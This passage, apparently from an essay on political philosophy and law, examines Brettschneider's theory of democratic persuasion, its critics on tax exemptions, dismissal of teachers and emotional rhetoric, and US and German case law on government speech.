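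One baseline Alexander considers, which would explain the Bob Jones ruling, is the worst treatment the government could lawfully give everyone. Congress could abolish the tax exemption for all charities, so on this view the exemption is a bonus that the state may withhold from some of them. Alexander shows that, by the same reasoning, a state that could lawfully tax all groups of a certain income at 95% could impose that rate on illiberal groups alone, charge the others nothing, and call the difference a subsidy. If it could ban all demonstrations near schools, it could ban only those held by illiberal groups. A college that needs more police and fire protection than its taxes pay for would also be receiving a subsidy, which the state might then withdraw.

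Brettschneider tries to prevent this by giving hate groups a right to the resources they need to express their views. If a city lets other groups hold rallies that cost the public money, it must let hate groups do the same. Alexander calls this inconsistent because, by the same baseline, permission to hold such a rally is also a subsidy. Brettschneider's exception for these resources is sensible, but Alexander is right that it can't rest on a difference between penalising a group and declining to subsidise it.

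A more natural baseline is how the state treats comparable groups, and by that standard a tax exemption doesn't look much like a bonus. According to *Symmetry and Speech*, the IRS turned down only 72 of 91,981 applications for tax-exempt status in 2018, or about one in 1,300. More than 1.5 million organisations had the status in 2023, including groups on both sides of the debates over abortion and guns. When nearly every applicant gets a benefit, a state that refuses it to one group because of its opinions singles that group out for a burden. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California offered veterans a property tax exemption but denied it to those who advocated overthrowing the government, and the Court compared this to fining them for their speech.

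Competitive grants are different. An arts agency has to turn down most applicants, so a theatre that gets nothing is in the same position as most of the others. Similarly, a health department that pays a charity to campaign against smoking doesn't penalise charities that would rather promote smoking.

Lever gives a reason to distrust any baseline set by what groups already have. She argues that if the Catholic Church now runs hospitals and adoption services better than its competitors, that is largely because it enjoyed unjustified advantages in the past, so the state may move its subsidies elsewhere. Her argument supports reviewing old privileges whatever their holders believe, so it does not help justify defunding a group for its opinions. She also asks why a group should have to qualify for tax exemption before it can receive public money for a specific service, since a church unfit for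 a general subsidy might still run a good soup kitchen.

Brettschneider accepts that refusing resources can amount to coercion when a group has nowhere else to get them. His examples are a state that owns all the media and keeps hateful opinions out, and a state library that has the only copies of certain books and won't let hate groups read them. In the interview with Public Ethics Radio, he recalled a 1970s argument that people who could not get on television could not really exercise their freedom of speech. This helped the Klan get programmes on public access channels, but he thought the internet had weakened the argument.

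He borrows Rawls's distinction between a freedom and its *worth*, which is what a person has the means to do with it. He wants a just distribution of wealth, so that everyone can afford to turn down the state's money. This concession protects groups from losing their voice altogether, but it makes coercion depend on how rich a group is. Losing the same exemption could be persuasion for a wealthy university and coercion for a poor church. Few countries, if any, have the distribution of wealth that would solve this problem.

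### Paying for the other side's argument

Alexander argues that even official speech is coercive, because the state pays for it with taxes. An NPD voter whose taxes help pay for a government leaflet has less money to print his own. Parents who take their children out of public schools because they object to the lessons have to pay for a private school on top of their taxes.

Taxation is coercive, but here the state is forcing people to pay, not to change their beliefs. The NPD voter pays the same tax as a Muslim neighbour with the same income, and he cannot lower his bill by changing his mind. Pacifists help pay for armies on the same terms. A group that has lost its tax exemption over its views is in a different position, because it can regain the exemption by giving them up.

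Alexander also suspects that Brettschneider would object if the government campaigned for free-market liberalism and subsidised only the groups that supported it. Alexander says Brettschneider's reason would have to be that he sees such partisanship as a kind of penalty. But Brettschneider could object on his substance-based limit alone, whether or not the campaign penalised anyone.

### The teacher in the Klan

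Brettschneider imagines a public school teacher who promotes the Klan's views. He thinks the school may dismiss her even if she promotes them only in a newspaper article or a speech outside work. He argues that she has undermined her ability to teach equal citizenship, and that the state should not support hateful views by employing the people who endorse them. By contrast, the school could not dismiss a teacher for criticising its budget, which has nothing to do with equal citizenship.

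Brettschneider admits that firing a public employee over ties to the Klan might seem coercive. He replies that the state isn't trying to stop everyone from adopting the Klan's views, and that nobody has a general right to a public job. He reasons similarly about Samuel Alito, whom senators questioned about his Princeton club before confirming him to the Supreme Court. If they had voted him down, Alito would still have had the right to belong to the club.

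These replies do not fit his own definition, under which the state can coerce a single person. The comparison with Alito is also weak, because a judge who does not win a promotion keeps his current job, while the teacher loses her livelihood. According to Billingham, Brettschneider's book defends the dismissal by saying that it is not the kind of coercion that violates rights. This defense has the same problem as the case of groups and their taxes, because the limit now depends on a separate account of what rights people have.

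A better justification for dismissing the teacher is that Black pupils and their parents could reasonably doubt that a Klan member would mark and discipline everyone fairly. A school that dismisses her for that reason can admit that it is putting pressure on her, because its purpose is to protect the pupils, not to change her mind.

Billingham asks how far Brettschneider's reasons for dismissing teachers extend. He describes a religious teacher who believes that wives should look after the children while husbands earn the income. The teacher treats boys and girls equally and never mentions this belief in class. Brettschneider often relies on a demanding idea of equal citizenship, which the belief seems to conflict with, so the teacher could lose his job. So could a teacher who publicly opposes gay marriage. Both of Brettschneider's reasons might even apply to a belief that a teacher never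 expresses, since it could still affect his teaching and the state would still be paying him.

The argument about state support applies to all public employees. Billingham notes that in 2015 the public sector employed 15.3% of workers in the United States, 16.4% in Britain and an average of 18.1% across OECD countries. Brettschneider could reply that officials need not investigate what every employee thinks. Billingham accepts this but points out that the theory would still permit the dismissals. Limiting the theory to jobs in which a person's views might affect the work would perhaps protect postal workers, but it could still keep many religious conservatives from becoming teachers, doctors or civil servants.

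If the school relies on the requirements of the job, it can apply a narrower rule. It can require all its teachers to teach the curriculum and treat pupils equally, and the traditionalist who does both keeps his post. The Klan member has joined an organisation whose purpose is to deny some of her pupils equal standing, and they should not have to be mistreated before the school can dismiss her. Some cases in between will still be difficult, such as a teacher who campaigns for employers to reserve the best jobs for men, which gives the girls in his class reason to wonder how he will treat them.

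### Giving up the subsidies or admitting coercion

Billingham concludes that defenders of democratic persuasion must either keep a strict rule against coercion and stop supporting the use of tax exemptions to put pressure on groups, or keep supporting it and admit that the state may sometimes coerce people over their views. If they choose the second option, they have to explain why the state may not simply ban those views.

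The first option would limit the state to speeches, monuments, holidays and lessons. That would weaken Brettschneider's case, because he often points to subsidies when critics doubt that official speech will change anyone's mind. The state would also have to let Westboro keep its exemption. Billingham does not think this would make the state complicit in what the church preaches, because the state grants exemptions for purposes of its own, such as encouraging an active civil society. He also warns that religious groups under financial pressure may feel that the state is attacking them and retreat into their own schools and charities, and that some may become more extreme.

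Those who choose the second option need to distinguish acceptable coercion from bans. Brettschneider suggested one way to Public Ethics Radio when he said that less is at stake in decisions about subsidies than in decisions to jail people. That is true, but severity cannot fully explain the distinction. A $50 fine for handing out a racist leaflet would cost the person fined far less than a lost exemption costs a university, and Bennett's imagined law against racist slogans carried only a short period of community service. If only severity mattered, Brettschneider would have to prefer these penalties to the loss of an exemption.

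It may help to rely less on the word "coercion". The legal scholar R. George Wright argues that the law has no reasonably determinate idea of coercion and does not need one. A state could ask instead whether a burden depends on what people believe and, if so, whether the belief or practice defeats the purpose of the money or job the state provides. Under this approach, the NPD voter has no complaint about his taxes, because they do not depend on his opinions. The IRS was right about Bob Jones University, because a college that threatens to expel students for supporting interracial marriage is not educating them on equal terms. Westboro should keep its exemption, because the state offers the same status to churches of every kind and Westboro's preaching does not defeat that purpose. Bans remain wrong because they take away a freedom people already have, rather than withholding something the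 state provides.

A government could redefine the purpose of a benefit to exclude its opponents, so the purpose has to be one that it actually applies to everyone else. In the spring of 2025 President Trump threatened Harvard's tax exemption, accusing the university of promoting political "Sickness" and saying that the status depended on acting in the public interest. Brettschneider could object that Harvard does not oppose equal citizenship. *Symmetry and Speech* argues that the government may not withdraw an exemption because of any viewpoint, which gives Harvard a stronger defence because it does not depend on who is judging the university's opinions. The article accepts that this rule also protects groups that many people accuse of hate speech, so the rule would protect Westboro too.

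## Must the state give reasons, or may it use emotion and rhetoric?

A government can try to bypass people's judgement without threatening anyone. In 2013 the Irish prime minister, Enda Kenny, apologised for the state's part in the Magdalene Laundries, which effectively imprisoned tens of thousands of women and used them as unpaid labour. Many had to give up their babies. Fox imagines a state-sponsored museum film that could explain why running the laundries was incompatible with treating the women as equal citizens, and could also play sad music over the worst moments.

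According to Fox, Brettschneider requires the state to give explicit reasons but also lets it use emotion and rhetorical skill. If the state can express the same values in two ways, it should choose the more convincing one, other things being equal. The rhetoric must be truthful and come with reasons. He rules out subliminal methods, as well as propaganda that avoids reasons and relies on mockery, character assassination or denying someone's humanity. A minister may therefore move an audience to tears over what the NPD wants to do to their neighbours, but she may not call the party's members vermin.

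Statues and public holidays also count as state speech, although a statue contains no argument. In his article, Brettschneider relies on what officials say on occasions like Martin Luther King Day, when they defend equal status and praise the citizens who fought for it.

Fox thinks these rules are too loose, because almost any message can avoid shunning reason "altogether", even a ten-minute film with one sentence of argument. He calls persuasion *extra-rational* when it goes beyond setting out the reasons clearly, for instance by using music, repetition or alliteration. He also complains that Brettschneider leaves the details to other theorists of rhetoric. One of them, Simone Chambers, distinguishes rhetoric that aims only to win from rhetoric that makes people think and see things in new ways. Fox wants the state to use only the second kind.

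### Values held without reasons

Fox begins with autonomy. He thinks that people want their lives to make sense to them, which requires acting for reasons, and that this matters most when they decide what kind of person to be. His example is someone who always makes room in a crowded pub for a person carrying more than two pints. She does this because she thinks of herself as the kind of person who makes room, not because she consults a rule, and she would be letting herself down if she refused.

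Equal citizenship could become part of someone's identity in the same way. But on Fox's account, she commits to it autonomously only if she endorses it because of the reasons for it. If she accepts it because of the music in the film, she has the right value but didn't adopt it for a reason, and the state has deprived her of a chance to work it out for herself.

The autonomy argument is weaker than it looks, because people often notice reasons through their feelings. Fox mentions but does not examine Jamie Dow's interpretation of Aristotle, according to which an emotion includes a judgement. Someone who is afraid, for example, judges that her situation is dangerous. If Dow is right, a viewer's anger about the laundries may be her recognition of an injustice, and the music may have helped her to see it. The argument is stronger against feelings unrelated to the subject, such as the pride a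 national anthem arouses.

Fox also asks what gives a state the authority to shape people's values. He draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that one person normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying than by relying on her own judgement. Fox gives the example of climate change, which people cannot solve separately, so each of them does better by following a common rule. When they decide how to act, the rule replaces their own weighing of the reasons.

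But Raz's account concerns what people do, not what they think. A citizen can obey a rule she believes is foolish, and it is useful for her to keep thinking about it because governments make serious mistakes. Deciding who she wants to be, unlike dealing with the climate, does not require a common plan. Fox concludes that a state exceeds the authority Raz's account gives it when it works on her feelings to change her values.

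Brettschneider could answer that the state is only offering expert advice. Fox replies that advisers don't behave like this. A financial adviser whose client ignores him doesn't exploit her feelings about the national anthem or put up statues of the fund managers she didn't invest with.

The reply shows that state persuasion is more than advice, but not that it needs authority in Raz's sense. Raz explains when people have to obey, and Brettschneider leaves citizens free to reject everything the state tells them. A charity has no authority over anyone, yet it may put music in its advertisements. The state still needs a justification for using public money and its official standing this way. Brettschneider's best justification is the state's duty to explain why citizens have equal rights, which covers emotional appeals only if they help to explain.

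Fox's last argument is about stability. Brettschneider expects persuasion to make democracies more secure, but Fox thinks that values adopted without reasons do not last. Most people have changed their minds after a good talk, then returned to their old opinion when challenged because they could not reconstruct the argument. Similarly, a voter who opposes the NPD only because of a catchy slogan may have no answer when a clever party member argues with her. By contrast, someone who has reasoned her way to equal citizenship and made it part of her identity cannot easily abandon it, because she would have to see herself as someone who ignores her own reasons.

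Fox bases this on everyday experience, but other experience counts against it. Many people stay loyal to a country or a football club all their lives without being able to say why. Rawls didn't expect everyone to reach liberal principles by argument either. Badano and Nuti explain that he thought citizens might first appreciate the good those principles did for them and for people they cared about, and then come to affirm them. Such citizens may never have worked through a justification, but nobody has tricked them. Unlike the voter with the slogan, they can point to benefits that support their loyalty when someone challenges it.

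### A third limit

Fox would allow emotional appeals, but he proposes a third limit in addition to Brettschneider's limits on means and substance. Under it, the state may use extra-rational methods only to make citizens sensitive to considerations relevant to their public decisions that they might otherwise miss. The museum film may use music to draw attention to especially important testimony, but not just to make viewers feel what the director wants. Fox compares this to charity appeals. People in safe countries hear about suffering so often that they stop reacting, and a charity may overcome their indifference in order to make them reflect, but not in order to drive them to a particular conclusion.

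He admits that this makes everything depend on intention, so the same music could be acceptable in one film and wrong in another. That is a serious practical problem, because viewers cannot see a director's intentions, and the officials who commissioned the film may all have had different ones. Relying on intention is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of democratic persuasion, because the state always wants people to reach a particular conclusion, that citizens are equal. The limit would be easier to apply if it depended on the message, and specifically on whether someone who changed her mind because of it could say what she had learned or noticed.

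A victim's testimony usually passes. A visitor to the museum may know how many women the laundries held without understanding what it meant to lose a child there. A survivor can make her understand that loss, which bears directly on whether the state treated these women as citizens. The film could still mislead visitors by presenting an exceptional case as typical, but that would break Brettschneider's rule that rhetoric must be truthful.

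Suppose the government also puts the slogan "Equal means everyone" on every bus for a year. At first it may remind a passenger of something she had stopped thinking about, but by the hundredth time she sees it, it has only become familiar. If she agrees with it more strongly, she could not say why. Repeating the slogan to persuade her fails Fox's test, though Brettschneider might allow it if the government published its reasons alongside. A better defence of the slogan is that it may reassure a passenger whom the NPD wants to deport.

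A public holiday is harder to judge, because a day off work gives nobody a reason to believe in equality. But by naming the day after King, the state draws attention to his cause, and teachers and officials can use the occasion to explain it. The holiday then meets Fox's limit. It would not if the state filled the day with flags and parades, so that people came to associate the state's values with national pride without hearing what those values were. How people mark the holiday now matters more than what the legislators intended when they created it.

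### The case for rhetoric

Ober (2014), a political theorist and classicist, makes the opposite complaint in *Democratic Rhetoric*, that Brettschneider is too nervous about rhetoric. He agrees with most of the theory but points out that the state will persuade people only if it speaks persuasively. Most of Brettschneider's examples of official argument come from Supreme Court opinions, which few people besides constitutional lawyers and political theorists read. Others include President Clinton's apology for the Tuskegee experiments and Mayor Bloomberg's criticism of anti-Muslim speech about a planned Islamic centre in New York. Ober thinks none of them belongs among the great democratic speeches.

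Ober lists ten possible examples of democratic persuasion, from the verses in which Solon defended his laws in Athens in 594 BC to Barack Obama's 2013 remarks about Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer had shot dead. He believes all ten give reasons for rights or democracy in some way, but also use stories, style and delivery to appeal to people's emotions and civic virtues. He asks Brettschneider which of them pass his own test.

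Obama's speech would pass Fox's test as well. When he said that Martin "could have been me", he gave listeners who had never been suspected because of their race a reason to think about people who had. John F. Kennedy's "Ich bin ein Berliner" is a less clear case. The line declares solidarity but argues for very little, so, like the slogan on the bus, it is easier to defend as reassurance.

Ober wants political theorists to develop a new account of responsible public rhetoric that shows when appeals to emotion are compatible with giving citizens reasons. Fox's limit could form part of that account. But Ober also wants speech that gets people to act. A landlord may turn away Black tenants even though he knows it is wrong, and a stirring speech might shame him into stopping without telling him anything new. Fox could allow the speech by saying that the landlord had grown numb to what he knew,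 like the people who ignore charity appeals. That seems reasonable, but it makes the limit much less strict, because most political speeches remind people of things they already know.

Ober's sample policies show why some limit is necessary. One would have Supreme Court justices explain their votes on equal citizenship briefly and in ordinary language, which fits Brettschneider's theory well. Another would make elected officials swear that they personally believe in equal citizenship. Those whose votes or public behaviour blatantly broke the oath would face exposure, fines or loss of office. A fine would be coercion even by Brettschneider's definition. Ober expects him to reject some, perhaps all, of these ideas and asks him to explain why.

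### Persuasion between friends

Badano and Nuti (2018), in *Under pressure*, defend rhetoric of a more personal kind. They place it between correcting a plain mistake and deliberately using a fallacy, and illustrate it with an imaginary conversation in Italy. Marco supports Lega Nord, a right-wing populist party that campaigned in 2015 against new mosques in Milan. His friend Francesca tries to change his mind in three ways:

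- **Labelling.** Francesca knows that Marco thinks of himself as an antifascist, perhaps because of his family. She tells him that his party's views resemble fascism and that supporting them makes him the kind of person he despises.
- **Analogy.** She compares the party's campaign with Saudi Arabia's ban on public Christian worship. If he condemns one, he should condemn the other.
- **Trusted authority.** Marco is a Catholic who believes Muslims cannot be good citizens of Italy. She reminds him that Pope Francis stresses what Islam and Christianity have in common.

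Badano and Nuti expect these devices to work best on people who see themselves as defenders of liberal values. A committed fascist would not mind being called a fascist. They take the idea of labelling from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who found that women could change men's behaviour by calling them "male chauvinists". The label is shorthand for an argument about injustice that people seldom spell out in conversation. Francesca also has to listen to Marco. She need not consider whether Muslims are inferior, but she should be open to the possibility that he is right about unemployment, and revise her own politics if he is. Badano and Nuti think her rhetoric could become manipulation if she is unwilling to do this.

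These methods belong to the duty of pressure, which falls on citizens and not on the state. One reason is that Francesca knows about Marco's family and faith, while a ministry does not. A government that collected such details about every voter in order to persuade them would give voters a new reason to distrust it.

The devices also have different effects when an official uses them. If Francesca calls Marco a fascist, he can argue back, and their friendship gives her a reason to be fair. A ministry that called him a fascist in an advertisement would come close to the character assassination that Brettschneider forbids. Quoting the Pope to Catholics would involve officials in religious argument. Analogy is the safest of the three for a state to use, because it gives the listener two cases to compare for himself. A minister could make the comparison with Saudi Arabia in parliament, and Marco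 could reply that Milan already has Muslim prayer rooms.

### How loud is too loud?

The state can also put too much pressure on people by repeating good reasons too often. According to Fox, Brettschneider accepts that the state's "massive power" could make its speech "in a sense overwhelming", but he thinks this objection fails as long as the state does not drown out other voices.

A better test of whether the state drowns out a group is whether it takes up space that others need, rather than whether it reaches more people. A government website displaces nobody, but a government that rents every billboard in a town before an election leaves a party nowhere to put its posters. If reaching more people were enough to drown out a group, the state could never answer a small one. The NPD, for example, was so small that one speech by the chancellor on the evening news could reach more people than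 the party met in a year.

As another test case, Ober asks whether the state might make all television stations carry its most important explanations of rights, or email them to every citizen, because they otherwise get lost among news and entertainment. A yearly address on every channel would displace other programmes for an hour and leave the NPD free to speak for the rest of the year, so it would hardly drown the party out. The better objection is that forcing private broadcasters to carry the state's message is hard to reconcile with their freedom of expression. Emails would not displace anything, and people could delete them.

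Ten such emails a day would be too many even if the NPD's website remained open to everyone. The drowning-out condition protects people who want to speak, but listeners also need room to think. Fox cites the philosopher George Tsai, who argues that even giving someone good reasons can be disrespectful when the persuader doubts the listener's ability to weigh them, conveys that doubt to the listener, and leaves her no proper opportunity to consider them for herself. A person who gets constant advice about an important decision may feel afterwards that the decision was not hers. Officials should therefore check whether people can get away from a campaign, as well as whether its opponents can reply.

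Unlike adults watching television, who can usually turn it off, pupils cannot leave the classroom. Fox accepts that educating young children in the state's values involves some compulsion. He wants teachers to rely more on argument as pupils grow older, so that the pupils can eventually endorse those values for themselves, and he would offer adults voluntary civic education. The best evidence that the state has not drowned out opposing views in a classroom is that pupils can argue for those views and get an argument in reply.

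## What do courts allow governments to say and teach?

Brettschneider wrote his limits for officials, and no court enforces them as such. But American and German courts have ruled on much of what he wants a state to do, and they disagree sharply. The First Amendment does not stop a governor from denouncing a political party on the state's official website. A German minister who did that would probably violate the constitution, even though Germany has a procedure for banning parties and the United States does not.

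### When is the government speaking?

American officials must be viewpoint-neutral when they regulate private speech. Under the *government speech doctrine*, that rule does not apply when the government speaks for itself. A court must therefore decide who is speaking before deciding whether officials may take sides.

Supreme Court justices defend the government speech doctrine on practical grounds. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of the Second World War, when the government printed millions of posters urging people to enlist and buy war bonds, and did not have to print others urging them not to. The example shows that a government must be able to promote its policies. The doctrine also allows a government to try to change what citizens believe about one another, but the example doesn't show that it should.

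It is harder to tell whether a government is speaking when private groups supply the message. Pleasant Grove City, Utah, had a park with 15 permanent displays, most of them donated, including a Ten Commandments monument. Summum, a religious organisation, offered a monument to its Seven Aphorisms, and the city refused. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), all nine justices sided with the city. Justice Alito reasoned that the monuments were the city's own speech, because governments have always used monuments to address the public, people who see one assume the landowner approves of it, and the city had chosen which to accept. He added that a park has room for many speakers, who eventually leave, but only a few permanent monuments. Under Summum's argument, he wrote, accepting the Statue of Liberty would have required offering a similar site for a Statue of Autocracy.

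Summum had asked that the city at least pass a resolution adopting the message of the monuments it kept. The Court refused, partly because monuments rarely have a single message. A statue of Pancho Villa in Tucson might honour a land reformer or a bandit. That reasoning is sensible for statues, but it means an American city can speak without giving any reasons or even a definite message. Brettschneider, by contrast, values official speech for the reasons it gives.

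Texas sells specialty licence plates, many designed by private groups, and the Sons of Confederate Veterans proposed one with the Confederate battle flag. The state board rejected it because many people found the flag offensive and associated it with groups that express hatred, according to FindLaw's text of *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015). The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the plates were government speech, partly because states had put messages on plates since Idaho advertised its potatoes in 1928, every Texas plate had "TEXAS" printed across the top, and the board had rejected at least a dozen other designs.

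Alito dissented, and the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court says Texas can keep Confederate flag off license plates* (2015) quotes his description of the plates as "little mobile billboards" for drivers' own messages. He had a point, since Texas also issued plates for the estate agents RE/MAX and the University of Florida's sports teams, and the state probably had no opinion about either.

Brettschneider could welcome the result in *Walker* but not the reason for it. Texas law let the board refuse any design that might offend "any member of the public", which would cover a plate supporting gay marriage as easily as one with a Confederate flag. His own test is whether a message denies equal citizenship, not how many people it offends.

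The Court has since become more careful about what counts as government speech. *Matal* concerned the Slants, a rock band whose singer, Simon Tam, chose the name to reclaim a slur against Asian people. The trademark office refused to register it under a law against disparaging trademarks, and the government argued that registered trademarks were its own speech. Alito replied that if they were, the government was "babbling prodigiously and incoherently", since it had registered both "Abolish Abortion" and "I Stand With Planned Parenthood". He also warned that officials could silence opinions they disliked by putting a government seal on the ones they preferred.

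Boston lost for a similar reason. Between 2005 and 2017 it let private groups raise about 50 different flags outside City Hall, at 284 ceremonies, and had no record of refusing anyone. Then Camp Constitution asked to raise a Christian flag, and the city refused. In the Supreme Court's *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022), Justice Stephen Breyer considered three kinds of evidence: the history of the form of expression, who the public would probably think was speaking, and how far the government had shaped the message. The history favoured Boston, and public perception was unclear. But the city had not looked at the flags beforehand, so the Court held that the ceremonies were private speech and the refusal was viewpoint discrimination. Breyer noted that a city can declare that its flagpoles are for its own speech, as San José does in a written policy.

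All nine justices agreed that Boston should lose, but Alito objected to giving control so much weight, because censors exercise control too. Under a British law of 1737, the Lord Chamberlain could refuse to license plays, and his office refused several by George Bernard Shaw, but that did not make the plays it approved government speech. Alito would instead ask whether the government is expressing its own view. That question is also better for judging democratic persuasion, because a state that only selects among other people's messages is not explaining anything to its citizens.

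Once a court decides that the government is speaking, the Supreme Court in *Shurtleff* relies "first and foremost on the ballot box" to keep it in check. Schiller (2025) argues that this check can fail when government speech has low visibility, because voters cannot punish what they do not notice. She also warns that officials who coerce private speakers can defend themselves by claiming that the government is only speaking. Small minorities, the people Brettschneider most wants to protect, are also usually too few to vote out a government that insults them.

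### Threats and conditions

The doctrine does not protect officials who back up their opinions with threats. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervised insurers that did business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she had pressed one of them, Lloyd's, to cut ties with gun-promotion groups and had hinted at sanctions if it did not. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim go ahead. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) quotes the central distinction, that Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA" but could not punish its advocacy by threatening companies she regulated.

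The courts' distinction between persuasion and coercion is close to Brettschneider's line between expressive and coercive power, and it also covers pressure applied through third parties. A governor may call the Klan a disgrace and say she hopes no bank will deal with it. If her banking regulator repeats this to a bank during an inspection, it may be a threat, even though the government never contacts the Klan itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) observes that courts must draw "fine lines" between convincing people and coercing them.

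Governments can also apply pressure through funding. In 2003 Congress offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, provided they did not spend the money on promoting prostitution and adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. Several groups challenged the policy requirement because they worked with prostitutes and feared losing their trust.

Chief Justice Roberts (2013), in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.*, agreed with them. He distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from those that use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The Court had earlier struck down a law barring public broadcasters that took any federal money from airing editorials, because a station that got 1% of its budget from Washington could not editorialise even with the other 99%. By contrast, the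 clinics in *Rust v. Sullivan* could still argue for abortion through separate projects. An organisation required to profess a belief cannot confine it to one project, since it can hardly oppose prostitution in its grant application and claim neutrality elsewhere.

Under this ruling, a state that funds classes against racism may require them to teach equal citizenship, but it may not require the charity that runs them to adopt that creed in everything it does. The state has more freedom in choosing its partners. Roberts said the case was not about enlisting people who already agree with the government, while Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought that was all Congress had done. Brettschneider could therefore still have officials give grants to groups that share the state's values. He could not have them require other groups to profess those values in exchange for grants, and his objection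 to making pupils recite a pledge suggests that he would not want to.

### Official insults to citizens

A government can violate the US Constitution just by speaking, without threatening or paying anyone. The First Amendment's Establishment Clause bars an official religion, and for decades courts asked whether a reasonable observer would think the government was endorsing a religion. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court abandoned that test and told judges to look to historical practice, which makes this limit on government speech weaker and harder to predict.

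The legal scholar Nelson Tebbe argues that the Constitution also limits which secular ideas officials may endorse, contrary to a common assumption that it bars only religious endorsements. In *Government Nonendorsement* (Law and Religion Forum, 2012), he argues that officials may not declare that "America is a White nation", even if the declaration has no material effects, just as they may not declare it a Christian nation. His later article of the same title argues that several parts of the Constitution, including the guarantees of equal protection, due process and free speech, together forbid any official endorsement that abridges "full and equal citizenship". His examples include racialised speech, official electioneering and the exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage.

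Greene (2013), in *Government Endorsement*, accepts many of these conclusions but says that Tebbe has the rule and the exception the wrong way round. American governments endorse things every day through school curricula, museums and campaigns against smoking. He lists four kinds of speech that are constitutionally suspect: disparaging people by race, promoting one religion over others, placing a significant burden on a woman's choice about abortion, and using the state's machinery to keep incumbents in office. (The third has lost its basis in the federal constitution since the Supreme Court ended the right to abortion in 2022.)

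Tebbe and Greene also disagree about which constitutional clause racist official speech violates. Tebbe suggests that it may violate freedom of speech as well as equal protection. Greene thinks the Free Speech Clause protects people whom the government stops from speaking, so it would apply only if official racism silenced its targets, and that a complaint about being treated as inferior belongs under equal protection. Greene's view seems clearer, because a woman whose governor calls her race inferior suffers a wrong whether or not she goes on speaking. Greene does think the Free Speech Clause might support his condition that the state must reveal itself as the speaker. In a 2005 case about government beef advertisements that ranchers had to pay for, Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the government should have to make clear that the advertisements were its own.

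Tebbe and Greene disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would stop a racist town council from telling minorities that they do not belong, but neither would require the council to tell them that they do. Greene points out that Tebbe asks when official speech violates particular constitutional rights, whereas Brettschneider and his critics ask how far a state should try to persuade its citizens. The legal scholar Helen Norton, whose book Jacobs (2021) reviewed, has also addressed Tebbe's question.

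Even these limits can be hard to enforce in court. Carlos Moore, a Black lawyer in Mississippi, sued over the Confederate emblem on the state flag, arguing that it told Black citizens they were inferior. In *Moore v. Bryant* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether he was right, because feeling stigmatised by the flag did not give him standing to sue. Mississippi's legislature retired the flag in 2020.

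### Why German ministers have to hold back

German judges also begin by asking whether the government is speaking. If it is, officials must treat political parties equally, whereas in the United States they are free to take sides.

The rule comes from Article 21 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which protects parties' role in forming the people's political will. Only the Federal Constitutional Court may declare a party unconstitutional, and until it does, every party has a right to compete on equal terms. This is why German law combines a power to ban parties with restraint on ministers. A ban requires evidence, a hearing and a strict legal test. If a minister could use her ministry to drive voters away from a party, she could inflict some of the same damage without meeting those requirements. The court has also long held that opinion should pass from the people to the state rather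 than the other way, and in 1977 it ruled against the federal government for advertising its achievements before an election. Greene treats electioneering as an exception to a general freedom, whereas much of the German law developed from disputes about electioneering.

In November 2015 the AfD called a rally in Berlin to show Chancellor Angela Merkel the "red card" over her refugee policy. Johanna Wanka, the education minister, published a press release on her ministry's website that said the AfD deserved the red card and accused its spokesmen of encouraging radicalisation. In its *Wanka* judgment (2018), the Constitutional Court held that she had violated the party's right to equal opportunity. A government may correct false claims and defend its policies, but it must do so factually, and the court rejected the idea that ministers may respond in the same tone as their attackers.

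The same officials may say much harsher things when they speak as politicians. In 2014 the family minister, Manuela Schwesig, told a newspaper that the first aim in the coming Thuringian election must be to keep the NPD out of the state parliament. The court found no violation, because she was taking part in the campaign and had not used the authority or resources of her office. In 2020 it ruled against the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, because his ministry had posted on its website an interview in which he called the AfD's behaviour subversive of the state. He was free to give the interview itself.

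The federal president may speak more freely, since he does not compete with the parties or control a ministry's budget. Speaking to school pupils in 2013, President Joachim Gauck praised citizens who took to the streets against "nutcases", meaning supporters of the NPD. The court ruled this permissible in 2014 and said it would intervene only if a president clearly neglected his duty to unite the country and took sides arbitrarily.

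Merkel's own case was closer. In February 2020 Thomas Kemmerich, a liberal, became premier of Thuringia with votes from the AfD. On a state visit to South Africa the next day, Merkel called the election "unforgivable" and said that its result had to be reversed. The government published her remarks on official websites. In 2022 the court ruled against her by five votes to three, finding that she had spoken as chancellor and that neither the stability of her coalition nor Germany's reputation abroad justified her remarks. Justice Astrid Wallrabenstein dissented, arguing that governing in a democracy like Germany's is itself party politics and that citizens know this when they listen to a chancellor.

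The dissent is persuasive about how people hear politicians' remarks. The government's logo would have changed few viewers' minds about whether Merkel was neutral, and Schwesig's remark surely damaged the NPD more than Wanka's damaged the AfD. The majority's rule makes more sense as a rule about resources. A ministry's website, staff and mailing lists belong to everybody, including supporters of the party under attack, and smaller parties have nothing comparable.

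A later ruling left more room for official criticism. Malu Dreyer, then premier of Rhineland-Palatinate, spoke out against the AfD in January 2024, after journalists revealed a meeting at which far-right activists had discussed mass deportations. The party complained to the state's constitutional court, which decided in April 2025 that she had interfered with the AfD's equal opportunity but had been entitled to do so to protect the free democratic basic order. The ruling comes close to Brettschneider's substance-based limit, since what a party stands for can now justify an official attack on it. It also brings back the difficulty with his limit, because premiers will be tempted to conclude that the basic order is in danger whenever a rival is doing well.

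Groups that are not political parties cannot rely on Article 21, but German officials still owe them a degree of objectivity. When an anti-Islam movement planned to march in Düsseldorf in January 2015, the mayor had the lights on public buildings switched off and asked residents to darken their homes. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2017 that a mayor may join in public debate but may not abandon rational argument, as this mayor had by turning off the lights. Fox, who wants officials to use emotion only to draw attention to reasons, would probably agree. Ober might reply that people remember civic rhetoric like a darkened city centre.

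### The official list of extremists

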